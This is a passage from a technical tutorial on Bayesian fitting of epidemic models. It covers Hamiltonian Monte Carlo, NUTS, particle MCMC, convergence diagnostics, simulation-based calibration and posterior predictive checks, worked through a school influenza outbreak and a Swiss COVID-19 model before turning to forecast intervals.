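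Correlated parameters cause more trouble, because no single step size works well. Early in an outbreak, the counts determine the growth rate, $\beta-\gamma$, much more precisely than they determine $\beta$ or $\gamma$ alone. Suppose they determine the difference to within 0.05 but leave each rate uncertain by 0.5. The plausible pairs then form a narrow diagonal ridge, about ten times as long as it is wide. Steps much larger than 0.05 usually land outside the ridge, so the chain has to take small steps in random directions. After $n$ random steps, a chain has typically travelled only $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of one step. Covering the ridge therefore takes about 100 steps instead of 10, and a ridge 50 times as long as it is wide would take about 2,500.

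Some versions of the algorithm estimate the direction of the ridge during warm-up and propose values along it, which works if the ridge is straight. Separate peaks remain hard for all versions. Chatzilena and colleagues point out that an algorithm that only proposes nearby values may take a very long time to reach a distant region of high probability, though in theory it eventually will.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

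Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) replaces the blind proposals with long moves guided by the shape of the posterior. It treats the current parameter values as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is minus the log posterior, so probable values lie in the valleys. The algorithm pushes the ball in a random direction, simulates its motion for a while, and proposes its final position.

The push is a *momentum* $r$, with one component per parameter, which the program draws afresh from a normal distribution at each iteration. The total energy is the height plus the energy of motion:

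$$H(\theta,r)=-\log\big[p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]+\tfrac12\,r\cdot r .$$

The slope of the surface changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the position. A computer follows this motion in *leapfrog* steps of size $\epsilon$, each with three parts. Here $\nabla$ is the gradient of the log posterior, the list of its slopes in each parameter, at the current position:

$$r\leftarrow r+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon\, r,\qquad r\leftarrow r+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla .$$

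After a number of these steps, the program compares the final energy $H_{\text{end}}$ with the starting energy $H_{\text{start}}$ and accepts the proposal with probability $\min(1,\,e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}})$. Exact motion would conserve energy, so the program would accept every proposal. The finite steps introduce a small error, and the accept-or-reject decision corrects for it.

For an example with one parameter, take the school's transmission rate and treat its posterior as normal, with mean 1.73 and standard deviation 0.05. Measure position in standard deviations from the mean, so that the gradient is simply minus the position. Start at $\beta=1.78$ with a momentum of −0.5 and a step size of 0.5:

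| Step | $\beta$ | Position | Momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.780 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1.761 | 0.63 | −0.91 | 0.606 |
| 2 | 1.735 | 0.09 | −1.09 | 0.594 |
| 3 | 1.707 | −0.46 | −0.99 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 1.685 | −0.90 | −0.65 | 0.619 |
| 5 | 1.674 | −1.11 | −0.15 | 0.633 |
| 6 | 1.677 | −1.05 | 0.39 | 0.628 |

After five steps, the proposal is on the other side of the posterior. The energy has risen by only 0.008, so the program accepts the proposal with 99% probability. A random jump of the same length would have been equally likely to go the other way, to 1.89, where the posterior density is about 1% of its value at the start.

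HMC's advantage grows with the number of parameters. According to Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, the computation needed for an independent draw rises roughly as the square of the number of parameters for Metropolis-Hastings with random steps, and as the power 5/4 for HMC. Going from 3 parameters to 30 would multiply the computation by 100 for Metropolis-Hastings and by about 18 for HMC. Each HMC iteration takes more work, however, because every leapfrog step requires the gradient, which means solving the differential equations again. Software computes the gradient by automatic differentiation, which breaks the model's code into elementary operations and combines their derivatives, so the modeller doesn't have to derive it by hand.

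### What NUTS automates

In plain HMC, the user chooses the step size and the number of steps. Too few steps produce another random walk, while too many waste computation because the ball rolls back towards where it started, as it begins to do at step 6 in the table. Finding a good number used to take trial runs and some experience in reading them.

The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), Hoffman and Gelman's version of HMC, chooses the number of steps at each iteration. Its basic rule is to stop when another step would bring the ball closer to its starting point, which happens when the product of displacement and momentum becomes negative. At step 6 the displacement is −2.05 and the momentum is 0.39, so the product is negative and the path has made a U-turn.

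Stopping as soon as the path turns back would give wrong answers. The same rule applied from the end of the path might not lead back to the start, which would upset the balance of moves between points that keeps the chain on the posterior. NUTS avoids this by extending the path both forwards and backwards in time. It adds 1 step, then 2, then 4, each time in a randomly chosen direction, and keeps doubling until some section of the path starts to turn back. It then picks the next draw from the points along the path, leaving out those that would break the balance.

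NUTS also adjusts the step size during warm-up until the average acceptance rate reaches a target, which is 0.8 by default in Stan. Stan's version estimates a scale for each parameter at the same time. The warm-up draws are unusable partly because the sampler was still changing these settings.

In Hoffman and Gelman's tests, NUTS was at least as efficient as carefully tuned HMC, even without counting the work of tuning. According to *Towards practical PDMP sampling* (2025), Stan's well-engineered version arguably made HMC the standard choice for general Bayesian work.

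### Discrete unknowns and particle MCMC

HMC can't sample an unknown that takes only whole-number values, because it follows a slope and there is none between 3 and 4. In an epidemic model, such an unknown might be the number of boys who brought influenza back to school, or the day a control measure began to work. If there are only a few possible values, the program can add up their likelihoods, each weighted by its prior probability. With between one and ten initial cases, for example, it solves the equations ten times and sums the ten weighted likelihoods. HMC then samples the remaining parameters as usual.

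In a stochastic SIR model, the true number of infectious boys on each day is random and unknown, so the likelihood is a sum over every possible history of the outbreak. If that number could be anything from 0 to 763 on each of 14 days, there would be about $10^{40}$ histories, far too many to add up one by one.

Particle MCMC estimates that sum by simulation. Endo, van Leeuwen and Baguelin, in *Introduction to particle Markov-chain Monte Carlo for disease dynamics modellers*, recommend it for models that combine random transmission with imperfect data. For each proposed set of rates, a *particle filter* works through the data one day at a time:

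1. Simulate many copies of the epidemic, called particles, forward by one day.
2. Weight each particle by the probability of that day's count, given the particle's state.
3. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which copies the good matches and drops most of the bad ones.
4. Repeat for the next day.

The average weight on each day estimates the probability of that day's count, given the earlier counts. The product of these averages estimates the likelihood, which Metropolis-Hastings uses in its acceptance ratio. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, which is provably enough for the chain to settle on the exact posterior.

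Too much noise can still ruin a run, because if the likelihood estimate for the current values happens to be much too high, the chain rejects almost every proposal and gets stuck. *Particle MCMC*, an online tutorial that fits a model with an extra stage to the school outbreak, gives a rule of thumb that the variance of the log-likelihood estimate should be between 1 and 3. The variance was about 60,000 with 25 particles, 6.6 with 50, 3.6 with 75 and 1.8 with 100. The tutorial uses 75 to save time, although this puts the variance slightly above the recommended range. Its chain of 8,001 iterations carried about as much information on $\beta$ as 325 independent draws, judging by the standard errors it prints.

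Epidemiologists use particle MCMC on real problems. *Comparison of stochastic and deterministic models for gambiense sleeping sickness*, for example, uses it to fit 14 parameters for each location. But particle MCMC has the same difficulty with correlated parameters as other random walks. In *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research*, Wieland, Waßmuth and colleagues (2026) used 200 particles and four chains of 50,000 iterations each. For a stochastic SIR model, the results agreed closely with a reference they computed by HMC on a finely discretised version. For an SEIR model with two virus variants, whose parameters were strongly correlated, the chains failed to converge on 2 of 12 simulated datasets. Rewriting the model in terms of quantities such as $\beta/\gamma$ and fixing the incubation period solved the problem.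 However, fixing a parameter may remove real uncertainty, and Wieland and colleagues advise caution about this in applied work.

### The school's posterior

The deterministic model of the school needs none of this, since $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $1/\phi$ are all continuous. Grinsztajn and colleagues fitted it with Stan's default settings. They ran four chains from different random starting points and kept 1,000 draws from each after 1,000 warm-up iterations, for 4,000 draws in total.

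| Quantity | Estimate | 95% credible interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$, per day | 1.73 | 1.63 to 1.84 | 2,544 |
| Recovery rate $\gamma$, per day | 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.63 | 2,275 |
| Overdispersion $1/\phi$ | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.33 | 2,271 |
| Basic reproduction number $R_0$ | 3.2 | 2.7 to 3.9 | |
| Recovery time, days | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.2 | |

The first three estimates are means and the last two are medians. The transmission rate is estimated more precisely than the recovery rate, with an interval of about 6% either side of the estimate, compared with 17% for recovery. The counts constrain overdispersion least, and the upper limit of its interval is eight times the lower limit.

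The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would give equally precise estimates. It is usually smaller than the number of draws, because successive draws from a chain resemble each other. Dividing a parameter's posterior standard deviation by the square root of the effective sample size gives the error in its estimated mean that comes from using a finite number of draws. For $\beta$ this is $0.05/\sqrt{2544}$, or about 0.001. The mean of 1.73 is accurate to about 0.001 as a summary of the posterior, while $\beta$ itself remains uncertain by 0.05. Running the chains for longer would reduce the 0.001 but not the 0.05, because more draws add no information about the outbreak. Chatzilena and colleagues ran five chains of 100,500 iterations each on the same outbreak and obtained 10,000 nearly independent draws.

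The estimates describe the posterior of this particular model, and a sampler can draw correctly from the posterior even when the model is wrong. Grinsztajn and colleagues give the usual values for influenza as an $R_0$ between 1 and 2 and a recovery time of about a week, and both estimates are far from these values.

### Warning signs

MCMC can sample the posterior poorly, and the draws alone may not show it. A chain that has explored only half the posterior still produces smooth histograms and reasonable-looking intervals for that half. Modellers use several diagnostics to catch this problem, but each misses some cases.

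*R-hat* compares the chains with each other. If $W$ is the average variance within the chains and $B$ is the variance of their means, then for long chains its basic form is

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{W+B}{W}} .$$

When all the chains have converged to the same distribution, their means are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. If two of the school's four chains had instead settled around $\beta=1.70$ and the other two around 1.76, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, R-hat would be about 1.2. Stan's official guide, *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems*, recommends at least four chains and an R-hat below 1.01 for final results, but accepts values up to 1.1 during model development. Grinsztajn and colleagues got values below 1.01 for every parameter.

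R-hat can't detect a region that every chain has missed. If the posterior has two separate peaks and each chain is equally likely to get stuck on either, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four chains end up on the same peak. R-hat is then 1, even though the samples miss half the posterior. More chains and widely spread starting points reduce this risk.

The effective sample size shows whether there are enough draws. For $n$ draws it is

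$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k}\rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between draws $k$ iterations apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9 and it fades geometrically, 4,000 draws are worth about 210. Stan asks for at least 100 per chain, or 400 with four chains. It reports a *bulk* value for the centre of the distribution and a *tail* value for the 5% and 95% points. For a forecast the tail matters more than people tend to assume: with 400 effective draws, the upper end of a 95% interval has only about ten beyond it. This diagnostic has the same weakness as R-hat, since the program estimates the correlations from the regions that the chains actually visited.

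A *divergent transition* occurs when the leapfrog calculation fails because its step is too large for the local curvature. The simulated ball then gains energy instead of conserving it. With a step size of 2.5 instead of 0.5, the energy in the example for $\beta$ would rise from 0.6 to 8.7 after one step and to 139 after two. Stan stops such a path and counts it as a divergence. Divergences are serious because the sampler uses the same step size everywhere. If part of the posterior is much narrower than the rest, the calculation fails as paths approach it, so the chain rarely enters that part and the estimates are biased.

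To deal with divergences, the Stan guide recommends trying stronger priors or a different choice of parameters, and raising Stan's target acceptance rate, which forces smaller steps, only as a last resort. Users usually raise the rate first. According to the guide, a few divergences are often tolerable during model development if R-hat and effective sample size are good, but not in final results. A run without divergences can still be unreliable, because a chain that never comes near the difficult region won't produce any.

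*Maximum tree depth* limits how many times NUTS may double its path in each iteration. The default of 10 allows about 1,000 leapfrog steps. Chatzilena and colleagues warn that when a sampler hits the limit, its draws reflect the cap rather than the posterior. Grinsztajn and colleagues, like Stan's documentation, treat hitting the limit as a matter of efficiency. They have the better case, because stopping early preserves detailed balance, so the chain still targets the posterior but moves more slowly. Hitting the limit constantly, though, may mean that the model itself is at fault. Stan also warns when the energy varies too little between iterations, which can mean that the chains are exploring the far tails of the posterior poorly.

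Grinsztajn and colleagues describe all these checks as necessary but not sufficient. In practice, HMC has an advantage over simpler samplers because it tends to produce clear warnings when it fails. Metropolis-Hastings has no equivalent of a divergence, so a modeller who switches to it to get rid of the warnings may leave the underlying problem unsolved.

### Simulation-based calibration

A stronger test is to give the sampler problems with known answers. In a simple version, Grinsztajn and colleagues drew one set of parameters from the prior, simulated an outbreak from it, fitted the model, and found that the posterior covered the true values. This can expose coding errors and numerical trouble. But the draw was $\beta=1.6$ and $\gamma=0.033$, which means a 30-day illness and an $R_0$ of 48, so the test provides little evidence about how the sampler performs on outbreaks like the school's.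 One dataset also can't show whether the intervals have the right width.

Simulation-based calibration repeats the exercise many times. The standard procedure comes from *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018):

1. Simulate a dataset as in a prior predictive check, and treat the parameters behind it as the truth.
2. Fit the model to the simulated data, and keep $L$ roughly independent posterior draws.
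3. For each parameter, count how many of the $L$ draws are below the true value. This count is the rank.
4. Repeat, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is working, the true value is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to $L$, because it and the sampler's $L$ draws all come from the same distribution. The model generated the true value and the data together, so given the data, the true value is itself a draw from the posterior.

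With 1,000 simulated datasets and ten bars in the histogram, each bar should hold about 100 ranks, though counts from 80 to 120 are consistent with chance. A U-shaped histogram means the true values fall too often at the extremes of the posteriors, so the posteriors are too narrow. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

Besides particle MCMC, Wieland and colleagues tested a neural network trained to produce posteriors directly. On the SIR model, its parameter estimates were close to the truth, and its epidemic curves fitted as well as those from MCMC. But the rank histogram for $\beta$ sloped upwards because the network's posteriors were consistently a little too low, a bias that the weaker checks did not reveal.

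The test takes a lot of computation with MCMC because it requires fitting the model hundreds of times. Its result is also an average over outbreaks simulated from the prior. With priors as wide as the school's, many of those outbreaks look nothing like the real one, so a sampler could do well on most of them but badly on the ones that resemble it.

Uniform ranks don't prove that the posterior is right, either. A faulty program that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would pass the check for every parameter, because the true value also came from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) addresses this by also ranking other quantities, including ones that depend on the data. The likelihood is a good choice because the true parameters usually fit their own simulated data much better than random draws from the prior do. With the faulty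 program, the likelihood of the true parameters would therefore usually rank near the top.

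## Testing the fitted model and repairing it

R-hat, divergences and simulation-based calibration test whether the draws come from the posterior of the model as written. A sampler can pass these checks even when the model is wrong, so modellers also have to compare the fitted model with data from the outbreak.

### Posterior predictive checks

The usual comparison is a *posterior predictive check*. It works like a prior predictive check, except that the parameters come from the posterior and the modeller compares the simulated outbreaks with the real one.

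The table shows this for the school, using typical posterior values of $\beta=1.73$, $\gamma=0.54$ and $1/\phi=0.12$. Including uncertainty about the parameters would widen the ranges slightly.

| Day | Boys in bed | Expected by the model | Middle 90% of simulated counts, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 32 | 15 to 55 |
| 6 | 298 | 244 | 120 to 400 |
| 9 | 189 | 128 | 65 to 210 |
| 12 | 29 | 37 | 17 to 63 |
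| 14 | 4 | 15 | 6 to 27 |

Thirteen of the 14 real counts fall inside their ranges, and the other falls just below its range. Grinsztajn and colleagues plotted a 90% band of this kind and concluded that the model fits reasonably well.

The order of the errors is less reassuring, because the curve is too high on the first four days, too low on the next seven and too high on the last three. Independent errors would rarely form runs like these. The real outbreak was more concentrated in time than the fitted curve, but the band is wide enough to hide the difference. The curve's wrong shape probably accounts for part of the estimated overdispersion, which widens the band and makes the check easier to pass. The check is also lenient because it uses the same counts that produced the estimates.

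A sharper check is to compute one feature of the outbreak, such as its length or peak height, for every simulation. The share of simulations whose value is at least as extreme as the real one is a *posterior predictive p-value*. The best features are ones that the likelihood did not use. For the school, the obvious choice is the number of boys who fell ill.

### The final-size check

The SIR equations fix the total number of infections once $R_0$ is known. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time:

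$$\frac{dS}{dR}=-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\frac{S}{N}=-R_0\,\frac{S}{N}.$$

If nobody is immune at the start, the solution is $S=S(0)\,e^{-R_0R/N}$. Let $z$ be the fraction of the population that the epidemic eventually infects. At the end nobody is infectious, so $S=N(1-z)$ and $R=Nz$. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S(0)\approx N$. Substituting gives the final-size equation:

$$z=1-e^{-R_0z}.$$

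The final-size equation, $z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$, where $z$ is the fraction of people eventually infected, has no simple solution, but repeated substitution works. With $R_0=3.2$ and a first guess of 0.9, the right-hand side gives 0.944, then 0.951, and settles at about 0.953. This predicts that 727 of the 763 boys would be infected, but the school recorded 512, or 67%.

Uncertainty about $R_0$ doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ends of its 95% credible interval, 2.7 and 3.9, imply about 699 and 746 infections. Getting 512 from this equation requires an $R_0$ of 1.66, almost six posterior standard deviations below the estimate, so essentially none of the 4,000 draws would be that low. Michael Li, in *An Epidemic Enigma* (2023), points out that the textbook examples match the daily counts well but omit a check of the final size.

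The fitted model can match the daily counts and miss the total because it has too many patients, and they recover too fast. The 14 counts add up to 1,559 boy-days in bed, which is about three days for each of 512 boys. The model has 727 boys in bed for 1.85 days each, or about 1,350 boy-days.

### Unrecorded infections

Some boys may have caught the virus without going to bed, so the true number of infections could be well above 512. If the total was 727, about 30% of infections are missing from the record. That isn't absurd for influenza, which often causes mild illness.

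But the fitted model does not allow for unrecorded infections. It sets the expected number of boys in bed equal to the number infectious, so it predicts that 727 boys went to bed. Allowing for unrecorded infections requires another parameter, the share of infected boys who went to bed, and adding it changes the other estimates. Suppose that nearly every boy caught the virus and two-thirds of them went to bed. The 298 boys in bed at the peak then represent about 445 infectious boys, or 58% of the school. An SIR epidemic peaks that high only if $R_0$ is about 7. So unrecorded infections might explain the total, but they would not support the estimate of 3.2 for $R_0$.

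The evidence for them is thin. *Efficient data augmentation for fitting stochastic epidemic models to prevalence data* (2016) puts the share of boys infected at roughly 90%, but it cites two reports, one of which describes Christ's Hospital, a school in the south of England, so the figure may come from a different outbreak. The same paper estimated the probability of detecting a case along with the SIR rates and found it to be high, which counts against a large hidden epidemic, but that estimate depends on the SIR curve being right. Antibody tests on a sample of the boys would be much better evidence than the daily counts.

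### A different model of the school

Avilov and colleagues found that the usual models could not match the counts of boys in bed, the counts of convalescent boys and the total of 512 boys who fell ill all at once. When they fitted the models to the bed counts alone, the typical error (root mean square) was 12.3 boys for SIR and 11.1 for SEIR, but in both models nearly the whole school fell ill. Letting some boys start out immune brought the total down to 512, but it raised the typical error to about 16 boys and made the modelled outbreak last too long.

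They next built a deliberately overflexible model, which let the data determine how long boys spent in each stage of the illness. Its results guided the design of a simpler one with six stages: susceptible, exposed, infectious, in bed, convalescent and recovered. Boys transmit the virus only in the infectious stage, while they are still up and about. Three features set this model apart from an SEIR model with extra stages:

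- The infectious stage lasts exactly 1.86 days for everyone.
- The exposed stage lasts 2.98 days for some boys, but 68% of those infected skip it and become infectious at once.
- Time in bed averages 3.0 days and convalescence 1.9 days. Each consists of ten short sub-stages in a row, which makes very brief stays rare. The standard deviation of the time in bed is then about 0.95 days, whereas an exponential distribution with the same mean would have one of 3 days.

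The fit is far better, with a typical error of 3.4 boys for the bed counts and 7.1 for the convalescents. But it implies a quite different outbreak, in which $R_0$ is 8.1, about 249 boys are immune from the start, and the epidemic ends because it has infected everyone else. Avilov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the immunity. A vaccine given to 630 boys the previous October did not contain H1N1 but may have given some cross-protection, or boys in some houses may never have been exposed to the virus.

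The match to 512 is weak evidence for the model, because the fitting procedure was designed to match that number. Fitting the model without that target still gave 518, which is stronger evidence. A simplified version, fitted in Stan without using the total, estimated that 573 boys were susceptible, with a 95% credible interval of 453 to 719. When this version instead assumed that every boy was susceptible, its typical error was 26 boys for the bed counts and 45 for the convalescent counts. So the convalescent counts, which most modellers ignore, are the clearest evidence in the daily data against the standard assumption that every boy was susceptible.

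The individual parameters are much less certain. Avilov and colleagues found other settings of their model, with no immune boys at all, that also fit reasonably well and reproduce the total. They concede that the skipped exposed stage could be an artefact of this dataset. The Stan version has a transmission rate of 6.2 per day over two infectious days, which implies an $R_0$ of about 12 rather than 8. Tverskoi and Rempala object to the model's complexity, the risk of overfitting and the unusually high $R_0$. These objections are fair if the model is to be used for forecasting. There is still a strong case for separating infectious boys from boys in bed and for rejecting exponentially distributed stays, but $R_0$ could be anywhere from about 3 to 12.

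Michael Li, in *Modeling for a purpose* (2025), prefers a simple SIR model with a parameter that changes over time, and argues that modellers should validate a calibrated model on independent data before using it to inform policy. With 14 days of data from one school, little independent data is available.

When several models remain plausible, a modeller can also average them, giving more weight to those that make the observed data more probable. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) does this for seven models of a 1971 influenza epidemic on the island of Tristan da Cunha. The average had a slightly larger error than the most accurate single models, but it predicted that a second wave was likely, which three models with similar or smaller errors did not.

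### Seven versions of a Swiss COVID-19 model

Grinsztajn and colleagues also applied the school's SIR model to the 30,994 COVID-19 cases that Switzerland reported from February to June 2020. It failed badly, and they revised it six times. The numbers in the table come from the Stan tutorial's runs, which kept 2,000 draws for each version.

| Version | Warnings and symptoms | Inferred cause | Change made next |
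|---|---|---|---|
| 1. SIR | R-hat of 1.54, 5 divergences, 16 draws at the tree-depth limit; predictions far from the data | Most infections never reach the records | Estimate a reporting rate |
| 2. SIR with reporting rate | No warnings; predicted wave skewed and shifted in time | No incubation stage | Add an exposed group and estimate the initial number of infections |
| 3. SEIR | R-hat of 1.54, 11 divergences; one chain with an incubation time under half a day | Prior on incubation too weak | Use an informative prior centred on 6 days |
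| 4. SEIR with informative prior | R-hat of 1.76, 67 divergences; reporting rates of 0.4% and 0.6% in different chains | Only immunity can make cases fall | Let the lockdown reduce transmission |
| 5. Lockdown effect added | 32 divergences, too few effective draws; reporting rate still very low | Immunity and lockdown both explain the fall | Add an antibody survey |
| 6. Survey added | 739 draws at the tree-depth limit, 2 divergences | Small steps explore parts of the posterior slowly | Raise the tree-depth limit from 10 to 13 |
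| 7. Greater tree depth | None; predictions match the data | | |

Version 1 was very unlikely to work because it treated reported cases, which amounted to 0.36% of the population of 8.57 million, as all the infections. With constant rates, an SIR epidemic can't grow as fast as COVID-19 did in March 2020 and then start to decline while 99.6% of the population is still susceptible. No parameter values fitted the data well, and different chains settled in different regions of poor fit.

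Version 2 is the most instructive because its predictions were clearly wrong even though the sampler passed every check. All four chains agreed, R-hat was below 1.01, and there were no divergences. Only the posterior predictive check revealed the problem. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a folk theorem among statisticians that trouble with the sampler often means trouble with the model. Version 2 shows that a sampler can also run smoothly on a bad model.

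The split in version 3 follows from the early growth of an SEIR epidemic. If cases grow at rate $r$ while nearly everyone is susceptible, and people leave the exposed group at rate $\kappa$, the equations require

$$\beta=(r+\gamma)\left(1+\frac{r}{\kappa}\right).$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.4 per day. The transmission rate must then be 0.66 if the incubation time is half a day, and 1.32 if it is six days. Early growth is the same in both cases, but $R_0$ is 1.65 in the first and 3.3 in the second. The chains split in the same way, between short incubation with low transmission and long incubation with high transmission. Other studies had already estimated the incubation time at five to six days, so Grinsztajn and colleagues used a prior with a mean of 6 days and a standard deviation of 1.

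This made the warnings worse, because it left a bigger problem in place. In version 4, the reporting rate was about 0.38% in two chains and about 0.59% in the other two. Dividing the reported cases by these rates gives 8.2 million and 5.3 million infections, or 95% and 61% of Switzerland's population. Grinsztajn and colleagues describe rates from 0.3% to 0.8% across their runs. Any rate below 0.36% implies more infections than the country has people, and 0.3% implies 10.3 million. (They give over 10 million for a rate of 0.5%, but the correct figure is 6.2 million.) Even the less extreme values were impossible, since antibody surveys in Geneva had found that only about a tenth of the population had been infected.

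Version 5 therefore multiplies the transmission rate by a function that falls smoothly after the lockdown:

$$f(t)=\eta+\frac{1-\eta}{1+e^{\xi(t-t_1-\nu)}}.$$

Here $t_1$ is the date of the lockdown, $\nu$ is the delay until it reaches half its effect, $\xi$ sets how abruptly transmission falls, and $\eta$ is the share of transmission that remains afterwards. The new function gave the model a realistic mechanism for a fall in cases, but the reporting rate stayed between 0.3% and 0.4%.

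### Why case counts were not enough

The difficulty in version 5 is one of *identifiability*, which is whether the data can distinguish one combination of parameter values from another. Cases rise or fall according to the average number of people each new case infects at the time, which is

$$R_0\times f(t)\times\frac{S(t)}{N}.$$

Case counts help estimate the product $R_0 f(t) S(t)/N$, but they do little to separate the effect of the lockdown, $f(t)$, from the share still susceptible, $S(t)/N$. With an $R_0$ of 2.7, if the lockdown cuts transmission by 73% and 10% of people are immune, the product is 2.7 × 0.27 × 0.90 = 0.66. If the lockdown does nothing and 76% are immune, it is 2.7 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.65. Cases shrink at nearly the same speed in both scenarios, and a lower reporting rate in the second can offset its larger number of infections.

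The shape of the curve gives some evidence for distinguishing the two explanations, because immunity builds up gradually and a lockdown acts within days. With noisy daily counts and flexible parameters, that evidence was too weak to decide between them.

The forecast depends on this distinction. If the lockdown ends in the first case, each infection leads to about 2.4 others and the epidemic starts growing again, while in the second case nothing happens. A model could therefore fit every count up to June and still be useless to a government deciding whether to reopen schools.

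Grinsztajn and colleagues found two signs of the problem in the draws. The posteriors for the three lockdown parameters looked much like their priors, which means the counts had provided almost no information about the lockdown. Plots of one parameter against another also showed strong correlations and odd spikes instead of the compact clouds expected from a well-identified model.

### Blood tests instead of more draws

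When R-hat is high, Stan prints a standard suggestion to run the chains for more iterations. This helps if the chains are mixing slowly, but it would not have helped with versions 1, 3 and 4. Longer chains describe the same posterior more precisely, so if the posterior contains two incompatible explanations, the longer chains will still include both.

The antibody survey broke the deadlock with a single number. In early May 2020, 83 of 775 people tested in Geneva had antibodies, or 10.7%. Grinsztajn and colleagues multiplied the likelihood of the case counts by the probability of this result:

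$$p(83\mid\theta)=\text{Binomial}\!\left(83\;\middle|\;775,\ \frac{R(t)}{N}\right).$$

The survey's 83 positives out of 775 would be practically impossible if most of Switzerland had recovered, which rules out immunity as the explanation. In version 6, only the tree-depth problem and a couple of divergences remained. For version 7, the tutorial also raised the target acceptance rate to 0.9. The final estimates were an $R_0$ of 2.7 (95% credible interval 1.9 to 5.2), a reporting rate of 3.3% (2.7% to 4.1%) and a 73% reduction in transmission due to the lockdown (53% to 92%).

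A rough calculation suggests that nearly all the information about the reporting rate came from the survey's 775 blood tests. Reported cases were 0.36% of the population and the survey found 10.7% infected, so the reporting rate should be about 0.36/10.7, or 3.4%. The survey's sampling error alone gives a range of 2.8% to 4.2%, almost exactly what the full model produced.

A weakness of version 7 is that it assumes Geneva's infection rate held for the whole country, which Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If the epidemic was worse in Geneva than elsewhere, the 3.3% reporting rate is too low. If 5% of the country had been infected instead of 10.7%, the same calculation would give a rate of about 0.36/5, or 7%. The posterior predictive check could not reveal such a mismatch, because the fit had already used the survey and all the other data. Grinsztajn and colleagues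 present the model as a teaching example, not a guide to policy, and recommend testing such models on later data not used in the fit.

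## From parameter draws to a forecast with intervals

Once a fitted model has passed its checks, producing a forecast takes little extra work. The program works through the posterior draws as follows:

1. Take one draw, for example $\beta=1.73$, $\gamma=0.54$ and $1/\phi=0.12$.
2. Solve the SIR equations with these values, from the first day of the data to the last day of the forecast. This gives an expected count for every date.
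3. For each future date, draw a random count from the observation model, usually a negative binomial distribution around the expected count, with the $\phi$ from the same draw.
4. Repeat for every draw.
5. For each date, sort the simulated counts and read off the quantiles. With 4,000 draws, a 95% interval leaves out the lowest 100 and the highest 100.

In *Daily Forecasting of New Cases for Regional Epidemics of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, Lin, Neumann and colleagues (2020) ran this procedure every day for the 15 most populous metropolitan areas in the United States. Their compartmental model had 25 differential equations and seven unknowns, including the dispersion of the negative binomial. The next day's count fell inside the 95% interval in the vast majority of cases. Accuracy further ahead depended on refitting the model as new counts arrived.

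In Stan, the generated quantities block produces the random counts and runs once for each draw the sampler keeps. The example in Stan's *Posterior Predictive Sampling* needs only one line, which draws a new Poisson count using the current rate. This takes very little time compared with fitting.

Each simulation has to take all its parameter values from the same draw. On the narrow ridge described earlier, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are each uncertain by 0.5, but the growth rate $\beta-\gamma$ is uncertain by only 0.05. If a program combined the $\beta$ from one draw with the $\gamma$ from another, the growth rate would be uncertain by about 0.7. Over a week, an error of 0.05 per day multiplies the forecast by 1.4, and an error of 0.7 per day multiplies it by more than 100.

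### What the simulation computes

Let $\tilde y_t$ be the future count on day $t$ and $\mu_t(\theta)$ the expected count that the equations give for parameters $\theta$. The simulated counts are draws from the *posterior predictive distribution*:

$$p(\tilde y_t\mid y)=\int p\big(\tilde y_t\mid \mu_t(\theta),\phi\big)\;p(\theta,\phi\mid y)\;d\theta\,d\phi .$$

For example, each set of parameter values gives some probability of exactly 180 cases next Friday. The integral averages these probabilities, weighting each one by the posterior probability of its parameter values. The draws already occur in those proportions, so the program can weight them equally.

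With negative binomial noise, the variance of the forecast splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y_t\mid y)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu_t\mid y)+\mathrm{E}\!\left[\mu_t+\frac{\mu_t^2}{\phi}\;\middle|\;y\right].$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(\mu_t\mid y)$ measures uncertainty about the curve, which shrinks as data accumulate. The other term measures the scatter of counts around the curve. A longer series gives a better estimate of the size of this scatter but doesn't remove it.

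### Credible intervals and prediction intervals

A *credible interval for the expected curve* leaves out the scatter, because the program skips step 3 and takes quantiles of the expected counts. A *prediction interval* includes the scatter and should contain the number the health department eventually reports.

Suppose that a city currently expects 100 reported cases a day and that cases are growing by 0.05 per day, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.01. Nearly everyone is still susceptible, so growth is exponential, and $1/\phi$ is 0.12. The forecasts are then roughly:

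| Days ahead | Median expected count | 95% credible interval for the expected count | 95% prediction interval for the reported count | Reported counts inside the credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 142 | 124 to 163 | 60 to 260 | 29% |
| 14 | 201 | 153 to 265 | 85 to 385 | 52% |
| 28 | 406 | 234 to 702 | 150 to 900 | 77% |

Both intervals are correct, but they have different uses. The credible interval is the right one for judging whether the underlying epidemic is growing. If a hospital manager used it to plan for the number of cases reported two weeks ahead, the actual count would fall outside the interval about half the time, even if the model were perfect.

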